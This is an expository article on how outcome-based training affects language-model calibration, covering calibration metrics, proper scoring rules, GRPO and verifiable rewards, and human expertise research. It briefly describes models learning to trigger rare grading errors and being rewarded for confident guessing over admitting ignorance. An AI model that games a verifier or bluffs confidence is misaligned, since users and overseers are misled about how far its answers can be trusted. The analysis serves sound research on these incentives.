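# How outcome feedback shapes the calibration of language models

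## Calibration, stated confidence and training on outcomes

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It answers almost every question a user asks, and its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Researchers therefore want each answer to come with a probability that it is right. A model is calibrated when these probabilities match how often its answers are right, so that 70% of the answers with a confidence of 70% are right. The idea is older than language models. Meteorologists developed much of the theory to judge weather forecasts, and psychologists applied it to people's answers to quiz questions.

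Developers now train models on outcomes, meaning signals about how an answer, prediction or action turned out. The signal may be a program's check of the answer to a mathematics problem, a person's rating of a reply, or whether an event the model forecast happened. Such training makes models more capable, but it often worsens their calibration, though it sometimes improves it.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

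*Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989) illustrates calibration with a forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on each of 1,000 days. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, it rains on exactly 700 of them. Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts, so no single rainy or dry day can confirm or refute it.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, regardless of the model's stated confidence. A model that is right 95% of the time but always claims certainty is accurate but miscalibrated, while one that is right 30% of the time and states 30% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated despite being inaccurate.

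The second model also shows that calibration alone can be of little use. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always outputs a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The equivalent in weather forecasting is the climatological forecast, which would predict the temperature in Seattle on the Fourth of July from the temperatures on past Fourths of July, ignoring current conditions. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes such forecasts as "calibrated by construction" but often lacking in sharpness, meaning how concentrated a forecast is.

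The constant forecast lacks discrimination, which means having higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. Users need discrimination to know which answers to double-check, and they need calibration when they have to weigh the chance of an error against the harm it would do.

### Three measures

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence (often ten bins of equal width), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

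$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. If a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence and seven are right, the gap is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. If it gives ten more with 60% confidence and five are right, the gap for those is 0.1, and the ECE for all twenty is 0.15.

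The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have confidences of 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence in the example would leave it unchanged.

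The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $q_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (q_i - y_i)^2$$

An answer given with 90% confidence gets a penalty of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The table shows all three measures for the same ten answers, seven of them right, under four ways of assigning confidence.

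| Confidence assigned | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to all ten | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 to all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 to five answers (all right), 0.4 to the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 to the same five, 0.8 to the other five | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

The overconfident first row scores 0.25, the same as answering "50%" to everything. Lowering the stated confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 removes the miscalibration and reduces the score by 0.04, the square of the gap. Distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, as in the third row, reduces it more. The last row is badly calibrated but scores 0.20, slightly better than the calibrated constant's 0.21. A Brier score alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a model is miscalibrated or just poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

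Groups of people can have similar Brier scores for different reasons. Yates and his co-authors gave the same 29 two-option questions to 62 people in China and 44 in the United States, who marked how sure they were of each answer. The two groups had almost the same Brier score, 0.226 and 0.220. The Chinese participants were better at separating right from wrong answers (discrimination), but they were also more overconfident. The median participant's confidence exceeded the share of right answers by 13 percentage points in the Chinese group and 7 in the American group. Similarly, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compared more than ten confidence methods on six families of reasoning models and found that the methods with the best discrimination were often not the best calibrated.

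ECE has several weaknesses. The most obvious is that a constant forecast can score a perfect zero. The result also depends on the choice of bins, because wide bins let underconfidence and overconfidence cancel. For example, a model might give five answers with confidence 0.6, all correct, and five with confidence 1.0, of which three are correct. In a single wide bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, so the ECE is zero. If each group has its own bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.4 in both, so the ECE is 0.4.

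Small samples have the opposite effect and inflate the measured calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 90% confidence, exactly nine will be right only about 39% of the time, and the measured gap will average 0.07 although the true gap is zero. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this bias is especially marked for perfectly calibrated models. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that its size can differ between models, so comparing them may not remove it. Because cancellation lowers the estimate and noise raises it, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two models on a small test set is weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

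### Proper scoring rules

A score used as a training target must be one that a forecaster cannot improve by exaggerating. Glenn Brier devised his score in 1950 so that a dishonest forecaster could not "play" it, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). Such a scoring rule is called proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well.

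The proof for the Brier score takes a few lines. Let $p$ be the true probability that an answer is right and $q$ the reported one. With probability $p$ the cost is $(1-q)^2$, and with probability $1-p$ it is $q^2$. The expected cost is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p - 2pq + q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first term does not depend on the report $q$. The second is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so only the honest report minimizes the expected loss. If the true probability is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for a report of 0.7 and 0.30 for a report of 1.0.

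Some scoring rules reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. The linear score, for example, is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If she believes an event has probability 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives her an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while reporting certainty gives her 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery list this score as improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

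The other standard proper rule is the logarithmic score, which assigns a loss of $-\ln q$ if the answer is right and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it is wrong. The derivative of the expected loss, $-p/q + (1-p)/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q = p$. The two rules differ in how heavily they penalize extreme claims. With $p = 0.7$, the expected logarithmic loss is 0.61 for a report of 0.7, 0.76 for 0.9, 1.39 for 0.99, and infinite for 1.0. The expected Brier loss for a report of 0.99 is only 0.29. Both rules have the same optimum, but they may rank two forecasters differently when both miss it, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that even unlimited data would not resolve the difference.

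### Reading a model's confidence

All of these measures take a confidence for granted. A language model offers several, and the choice between them affects the result.

Researchers can read a model's confidence in an answer from its token probabilities. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of an answer is the product over its tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Long answers get low products just because they have more tokens, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead, which is 0.71 here. Neither number is strictly the probability that the answer is true, because different wordings of the same claim, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", split its probability between them.

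Repeated sampling avoids that problem. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked a model the same question many times, used a second model to group the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. If seven samples in ten mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. This method requires many generations per question. Agreement also does not guarantee truth, because a model can consistently make the same mistake.

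Verbalized confidence is a probability that the model writes alongside its answer, such as "80%". It is available for almost any task, and people who see only the model's text can use it. But the number is also generated text, and it depends on how the prompt asks for it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or not.

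The remaining option is to train a separate classifier. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) collected a model's solutions, marked each as right or wrong, and trained a second language model to predict the mark from the question and the solution. This requires two large models instead of one. A variant called a linear probe uses less compute by fitting a simple formula to the first model's internal activations.

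These readings can differ for the same answers. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and it answered 63% of them correctly. Its average answer-token probability had the best discrimination of the readings they took, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its ECE was 0.36. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.66 and an ECE of 0.07. Verbalized confidence did poorly on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE of 0.37. They explain that the token probabilities are inflated because the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the answer's tokens are almost fully predictable by the time it writes them.

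A model's measured confidence in an answer can depend on the context in which it is measured. For five open models on four question sets, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer, its verbalized confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The token probability averaged 0.149 when the answer followed the question alone, and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it, which asked for a guess and a probability. The AUROC for token probability also rose from 0.568 to 0.757, above the 0.702 for verbalized confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the choice of context reversed which of the two signals was better. Changing how ECE was estimated moved the gap between the signals by at most 0.027 on average, while changing the context moved it by 0.287.

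That probably explains some of the disagreement in earlier work about whether verbalized or token confidence is better calibrated. It also means that the claim "the model is overconfident" is incomplete unless one specifies the type of confidence and the prompt.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A confidence of 50% can reflect either a lack of knowledge or randomness in the event itself. Yates and his co-authors describe a quiz question about whether London or New York is farther north. Someone who has no idea should say 50%, but after checking an atlas they could say 100%. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more information reduces it. For the flip of a fair coin, 50% is also the right answer, but *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that no further training data or context would improve it. This is aleatoric uncertainty.

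The boundary between the two categories of uncertainty is less clear for language models. An ambiguous question has several defensible answers, and knowing more about the subject will not help the model determine which one the user meant. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the two categories are not enough, since variation between sampled answers, for instance, mixes both. In one sense, a mathematical answer has no objective uncertainty, because it is either right or wrong once the model has written it down. Damani and colleagues raise this point and reply that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain whether the answer is right.

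ECE and the Brier score treat questions with fixed answers and forecasts of uncertain events alike, but the two behave differently in training. Checking the same answer to an arithmetic problem gives the same result every time, whereas an event with a true probability of 70% doesn't happen three times in ten, and a forecast of 70% then looks wrong even though it was correct.

### How outcomes enter training

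Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. For a text $y_1, \dots, y_T$ that follows a context $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the token that actually came next. This is the logarithmic score, applied at every token. Because the score is proper, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) draws the consequence that pretraining favors calibration, as long as the training text is representative of the later task.

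It is less obvious why calibration should carry over from single tokens to whole answers. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a mechanism. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where it puts 70% on its top answer. It could lower its loss by shifting some probability to other answers whenever it puts 70% on one, and long training should correct an error that is this easy to fix. But the model can make this correction only if it has some internal estimate of what its answer will be before it writes the first word. Nakkiran and colleagues prove one step of this argument in full and the others in weaker forms, and their experiments fit it. Across models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models (those with pretraining only) were reliably calibrated, by the sampling measure, when they answered in a word or a sentence. Base models that reasoned step by step first were not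 reliably calibrated, and neither were models with further training.

That further training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and the developer's algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty limits how far it drifts from its starting point:

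$$r = r_\varphi(q, o) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)}$$

Here $r_\varphi$ is the reward model's score for answer $o$ to question $q$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The outcome in RLHF is a predicted preference, which may not match the truth.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check called a verifier. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can compare an answer with the reference or run tests on code.

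Either kind of reward can drive Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained an additional network to estimate how good an answer the model could be expected to give. GRPO uses the model's other answers to the same question as the yardstick. For each question the model samples a group of $G$ answers, 64 in the original work. The verifier or reward model gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer gets an advantage:

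$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take eight answers with rewards of 0 or 1, two of them right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. On an easier question with six right answers out of eight, a right answer gets only 0.58 and a wrong one −1.73. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to the reward signal. (The division by the standard deviation has a side effect, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes: it favors questions on which the answers vary little in correctness.)

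The update then makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. All tokens in an answer share the same advantage, whether they belong to a decisive step or a digression. To keep the update small, the algorithm stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once the ratio of the new probability to the old one leaves a narrow range around 1, and many versions also penalize drift from the reference model, as in RLHF.

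A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one does not depend on the model's stated confidence. If the model writes "99% sure" next to a right answer, it gets the same reward as if it had written "55% sure", and a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. Damani and colleagues built on this observation in designing reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts a Brier penalty on the stated confidence from the correctness reward.

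## What makes feedback on outcomes rich or sparse

Psychologists have studied why experience makes some professionals good judges and others only more confident. Much of the difference comes from the feedback they get. Feedback is rich when it is plentiful, prompt, accurate and representative of the situations in which people will later use what they learned. Sparse feedback lacks one or more of these qualities.

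### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked" learning environments in 2001. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes a kind environment as one where feedback is accurate, plentiful and links each outcome to the relevant judgment. In a wicked environment, feedback is poor, misleading or missing.

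Hogarth's example was a physician in an early-20th-century New York hospital who was famous for spotting typhoid fever early. The physician believed that the tongue showed signs of the disease, and felt patients' tongues before predicting who would fall ill. The predictions kept coming true because the physician spread typhoid by not washing their hands between patients. Stated as probabilities, these forecasts would have looked very well calibrated. Seeing more patients would only have strengthened the physician's faith in the method.

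Hogarth and colleagues compare the learning setting, where a person observes how things turn out, with the target setting, where the person uses that experience to predict or choose. An environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches or differs only through random error. Their running example is a personnel manager who learns from past hires how well a test predicts job performance, then uses the test on new applicants.

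| Case | Relation between the two settings | Job-selection example |
|---|---|---|
| A (kind) | They match exactly | Test scores predict performance perfectly |
| B (kind) | They match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly |
| C (wicked) | The learning setting lacks part of the target setting | The company rejects everyone who scores below 10, so the manager never sees how they would have performed |
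| D (wicked) | The target setting lacks part of the learning setting | The local university lowers its admission standards and highly qualified candidates disappear from the pool, but the manager does not know |
| E (wicked) | They overlap only partly, for systematic reasons | High scorers get special treatment, such as excellent mentors, which improves their performance |
| F (wicked) | They have nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance |

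If 80% of the people hired with high scores do well, but 80% of the rejected applicants would also have done well, the test is worthless. The company's records don't show how the rejected applicants would have done, so the manager may conclude that the test works. Mentoring can also make the test look better than it is. If only 60% of the high scorers would have done well without mentoring, the manager wrongly credits the test with the other 20 percentage points. The typhoid physician (case E) made a mistake of this kind, since the act of predicting changed the outcome.

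Kind environments can be hard to predict. Hogarth and colleagues note that with enough noise, predictions in case B can be worse than in case C. More observations average out random error, but they may not reduce a systematic mismatch. Even a manager who knows that the records omit rejected applicants has no obvious way to correct for the omission.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to map their disagreements and found that they agreed on most points. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied experts whose intuition works, such as the commanders of firefighting companies.

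Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition requires two conditions: the environment must contain regularities that provide valid cues, and the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions and could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, using some cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Firefighters don't meet the second when they enter a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding, because they have had no chance to learn that situation. Cues can be valid without giving certainty, so Kahneman and Klein count poker and bridge as high-validity environments, where a skilled player can find favorable bets even though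 any one of them may lose.

Klein conceded that experienced professionals can have compelling intuitions without real skill, and that formal procedures sometimes outperform human judgment. Kahneman conceded that most intuitive judgments are skilled and successful. They still had different hunches about how common the exceptions are, and described their sharpest remaining differences as emotional rather than intellectual.

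Kahneman and Klein also agreed that feeling sure is poor evidence of being right. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments barely predicted performance, yet he still felt certain. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, not on how good it is, so redundant and flimsy evidence can produce great confidence. They recommend judging an intuition by how regular the environment is and by the person's history of learning in it.

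The rule has exceptions. In *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments*, Dawson (1995) reviewed research on physicians and described one group whose accuracy did rise with their confidence when they predicted whether seriously ill hospital patients would survive two and six months.

### Calibration in weather, bridge and medicine

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the early research on calibration and found that weather forecasters were well calibrated and most other people were overconfident. When people gave a range that should have contained an unknown quantity 98% of the time, the true value fell outside it in 20% to 50% of cases instead of 2%. The reviewers thought it natural to attribute the forecasters' good calibration to their daily practice with probabilities, but had little research on training to support this.

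An experiment in St. Louis shows how narrow the forecasters' skill could be. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, collected 771 sets of rain forecasts from 14 National Weather Service forecasters between November 1972 and March 1973. Each set included a point forecast, which gave the chance of rain at an average point in the metropolitan area, and an area forecast, which gave the chance of rain at one or more of twenty gauges spread across it. The point forecasts, the kind the forecasters issued to the public, were reliable, but the area forecasts were on average far below the frequency of rain somewhere in the area.

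The two probabilities can differ greatly. If each of the twenty gauges has a 20% chance of rain, the chance of rain at at least one gauge is 20% if rain always reaches all the gauges or none. If the gauges were independent, it would be 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. In real weather, the chance falls between these two values.

The Weather Service normally observed rain at a single official gauge, so its forecasters had years of feedback on point forecasts and probably little on area forecasts. Lack of feedback could therefore plausibly explain the error, but the experiment did not test this. Forecasters may also have confused the definitions. In a survey of almost 700 forecasters, Winkler and Murphy had found that only 40% preferred the official definition of a rain probability, while 36% preferred the area version. The researchers tried to prevent this confusion by printing the definitions on every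 response sheet.

Bridge players learn within minutes whether their predictions were right, since each hand shows whether the bidder could take the promised number of tricks. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) cites Gideon Keren's 1987 study of professional bridge players as evidence that experts with regular, clear feedback can be well calibrated in their own domain. It gives meteorologists and racetrack bookmakers as further examples. All three groups have repeated chances to learn, but they also chose their occupations and may have been good with probabilities from the start.

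Physicians have a mixed record. The best-known result comes from *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981, reprinted in a 2009 collection), in which Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead examined the probabilities that physicians at an outpatient clinic gave while treating patients who might have had pneumonia. People often report that when physicians were 90% sure, about 15% of the patients had the disease. Dawson reports 20% at the same confidence level, and the blog post *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage* gives 20% for an average confidence of 88%. The true figure is probably closer to 20%, but the gap between the physicians' confidence and the outcomes is large either way.

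Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead also found that the same physicians were sensitive to differences in how well each symptom predicted pneumonia, and that they appeared to use the base rate (how common pneumonia was among such patients) correctly. But their estimates were too high overall, which is a failure of calibration more than of discrimination.

One possible reason is that physicians fear missing a case. Dawson calls this anticipated regret. Physicians give a diagnosis a higher probability when it would be worse to overlook. A physician who says 90% may then partly mean "I should treat this as pneumonia". Dawson summarizes studies of other diagnoses that found estimates inflated in this way, so this fear probably explains some of the gap.

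The danger of missing a disease is unlikely to explain all of the overestimation. A missed heart attack is at least as serious as a missed pneumonia, yet emergency physicians judging patients with chest pain were generally well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.87. They overestimated the risk mainly when they put it between 30% and 70%. For sore throats, where a missed infection is usually less dangerous, physicians' average estimate of the chance of a streptococcal infection was 62%, when the actual rate was 8%. Physicians also overestimate in written cases, where no real patient is at risk. According to AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*, attending physicians given such a case put the chance of pneumonia after a positive chest X-ray at 95%, compared with 46% to 65% in the scientific evidence. After a negative X-ray, they put it at 50%, compared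 with 10% to 19% in the evidence.

Missing feedback is another possible cause. Dawson notes that cost, ethics and practicality often keep clinicians from ordering the definitive test, and without it they cannot discover that a diagnosis was wrong. A patient with a cough who takes antibiotics and recovers looks like a successfully treated case of pneumonia, whatever the illness was, whereas chest pain in an emergency room usually leads to tests that settle the diagnosis. A third possible cause is that clinicians neglect reassuring evidence. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found in *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings* that clinicians treating acute cough misused normal findings, which should have lowered their estimates. None of these studies varied the feedback while holding the disease constant, so they cannot show how much each cause contributes.

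A profession can also look better calibrated than another just because its questions are easier. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, describe a "hard–easy effect" in which people tend to be overconfident on questions they answer correctly 50% to 70% of the time and underconfident on those they get right 80% to 100% of the time.

Experiments on training avoid some of these problems. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions. After each session, they went over a graph of the person's calibration and several scores with them. People's calibration improved, mostly after the first session. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not at all to two others.

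Stone and Opel told some participants how overconfident they had been in their judgments about art history, and taught others about the art itself. Telling people about their overconfidence reduced it but did not improve discrimination, while teaching them about the art improved discrimination and increased overconfidence. Learning a subject and learning how often one is wrong about it are apparently different skills. Stone and Opel distinguish both treatments from plain outcome feedback, which tells people only whether a particular judgment was right.

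### Seven properties of feedback

"Good feedback" bundles together several properties that affect calibration differently.

The number of outcomes limits how precisely a probability can be learned. If answers of a certain type are right 70% of the time, the share of right answers in a sample of $n$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / n}$. That is 14 percentage points for 10 outcomes, 4.6 for 100 and 1.4 for 1,000. With only 10 outcomes, it is hard to tell whether a forecaster should say 70% or 85%.

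Delay reduces the number of outcomes that arrive in time to be useful. Someone who makes five-year forecasts gets the first results after five years, when the conditions behind the forecasts may have changed. Other events in the meantime also make it harder to tell which decision produced the result.

Random error in the verdict moves the target. Suppose an answer is right with probability $p$, and the grader reverses the correct verdict with probability $e$, regardless of the answer. The share of answers that the grader marks right is

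$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e.$$

With $e = 0.1$, answers that are right 90% of the time get a passing verdict 82% of the time, and answers that are right 10% of the time get one 18% of the time. A learner that matches its confidence to these pass rates will be underconfident about good answers and overconfident about bad ones. More data will not help, because the observed rates converge on 82% and 18%. The learner can still tell better answers from worse ones, because the better answers pass more often.

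Systematic error in feedback harms calibration more than random error does. If 70 of 100 programs are correct and 10 contain a bug that the tests never catch, the tests pass 80 and reject the other 20. A learner that trusts the tests will be 10 points too confident on average. It may also become certain that programs with the hidden bug are correct, and repeated feedback from the same tests strengthens that mistake.

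Selection can mislead a learner even if every recorded outcome is accurate. Say a clinic tells 100 patients that their illness is minor and is wrong about 10 of them. If those 10 go elsewhere for treatment, the clinic will have outcomes for only the other 90 and will see no mistakes. Choices can also cut off feedback. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option after a bad early experience and so never find out whether that experience was just bad luck.

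Chance in the outcome itself can make a correct forecast look wrong. Unlike an error in the verdict, it averages out over many outcomes, so it slows learning without biasing it. The main risk is overreacting to a few results.

Hogarth and colleagues' framework centers on how well feedback matches its later use. The St. Louis forecasters had plentiful, accurate feedback on one quantity but still misjudged a closely related one.

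A large number of outcomes compensates for chance, but not for biased selection, systematic error or a mismatch between training and later use. The number of training examples is therefore a poor measure of feedback quality by itself.

### Domains in which language models work

The table applies these properties to six domains where developers train models or people use them. The entries are rough judgments rather than measurements, and feedback varies within each domain.

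| Domain | Number and delay | Errors in the verdict | Outcomes that go unseen | Chance | Match with later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with checkable answers | Very many, within seconds | Few, though a right answer reached by faulty reasoning passes | Problems with no answer that a program can check | None | Good for similar problems, weaker for open-ended work |
| Code with tests | Very many, within seconds or minutes | Systematic: the tests miss some bugs | Later failures and maintenance costs | Little | Good for well-specified tasks, weaker for large projects |
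| Laboratory experiments | Few, after days to months | Measurement error, both random and systematic | Unpublished failures and untried experiments | Moderate | Uncertain outside the laboratory |
| Event forecasting | Moderate, after days to years | Few if the question is precise | Events that nobody asked about | High | Good for similar questions until conditions change |
| Medical advice | Many consultations but few known outcomes, after days to years | Many diagnoses never confirmed | Patients who do not return, and treatments not given | Moderate to high | Varies with the patient and the illness |
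| Long-range strategy | Very few, after years or decades | Severe: it is hard to attribute a result to a decision | Every option not taken | High | Poor, since situations rarely repeat |

Mathematics and code come closest to kind environments, which helps explain why developers use them so heavily for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Even in these domains, feedback is rich only for what the verifier checks. A test suite quickly shows whether a program returns the right values, but not whether another engineer will be able to modify it next year.

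Kahneman and Klein saw the same unevenness in people and called it "fractionated expertise". Auditors skilled at judging accounts receivable may be much worse at recognizing signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. So a field like medicine or coding is often too broad a category for deciding whether to trust a model's confidence. Within medicine, death in an intensive care unit is unambiguous and usually known soon. Dawson reports AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.90 for physicians' predictions of it, but their calibration varied, so clear outcomes do not guarantee good calibration.

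The rows for event forecasting and long-range strategy differ mainly in time horizon. Kahneman and Klein cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts made no better long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment, arguing that large historical developments are too complex to predict.

Forecasters have done better on questions with precise deadlines. Mellers and colleagues describe tournaments in which thousands of people forecast geopolitical events, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a certain date. The organizers put the top 2% each year into teams, and these "superforecasters" became more accurate instead of falling back toward the average. In one comparison on the same questions, they outperformed US intelligence analysts by roughly 30%. Feedback was only one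 possible cause, since the superforecasters were also more open-minded, scored higher on intelligence tests, worked harder and had better teammates. Still, their results show that people can forecast some uncertain political events.

### Where the comparison with people fails

Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that a chess master needs about 10,000 hours of practice. A model can generate millions of answers in a training run. When a program checks those answers, the model largely avoids the shortage of outcomes that is the main limit on many human experts.

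This advantage depends on a supply of new outcomes. Training a thousand times on the same 500 resolved events still provides evidence from only 500 events, and the model may memorize them. Training on more answers also exposes the model to more of the rare flaws in the feedback. If a grading error occurs once in 10,000 answers, a person who checks 300 will probably never see it, but a model trained on a million will encounter it about a hundred times and may learn to produce the answers that trigger it.

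The second difference is that a model starts with knowledge from pretraining. It has already processed textbooks, case reports and records of how past events turned out, while a new physician has to learn from patients and teachers. The model may therefore give sensible probabilities in a domain where it has had no outcome training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are calibrated on short answers, so later training can damage existing calibration as well as build new calibration.

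Pretraining text also has selection problems. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of failed entrepreneurs, who disappear from view, so observers overestimate the chance that a new venture succeeds. A model whose training text about business mostly covers surviving companies could make the same error, no matter how much of that text there is.

Developers also have more control over a model's experience than anyone has over a physician's. Hogarth and colleagues recommend making environments kind. In earlier experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, participants who watched simulated outcomes of random processes, one after another, gave accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. Developers can give a model far more of this kind of experience by building simulated tasks with automatic checks. But a simulation may omit whatever makes the real task difficult, so a model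 that is well calibrated in the simulation may not be well calibrated in later use.

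## Why rewarding only correct answers leads to overconfidence

Math problems with checkable answers provide some of the richest feedback a model can get, yet models trained on them often stay overconfident or become more so. This happens because the 1-or-0 reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, so a model gets the same reward whether it expresses doubt or certainty.

### The incentive to guess

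Suppose a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for both errors and abstentions. If a model has narrowed a person's birthday down to twenty equally likely dates, a guess has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" gets 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a student taking an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers. They prove that abstaining never maximizes the expected score under this grading. At least one possible answer is right, so at least one has a positive probability of being right from the test-taker's point of view, and giving that answer has an expected score above 0.

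Kalai and colleagues compare two hypothetical models with the same knowledge, one that indicates when it is uncertain and one that always guesses. If both can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 5% chance of guessing each of the rest, the first model scores 60 with no errors. The second scores 62 on average, with 38 errors, and ranks higher.

The same arithmetic applies during training. Suppose a model trained with GRPO answers a question eight times, with six replies of "I don't know", one wrong guess and one lucky guess. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the lucky guess gets an advantage of 2.65, while the other seven replies each get −0.38. If no guess succeeds, all eight rewards are zero and the question has no effect. Training therefore never favors admitting ignorance over a wrong guess, and it sometimes reinforces guessing.

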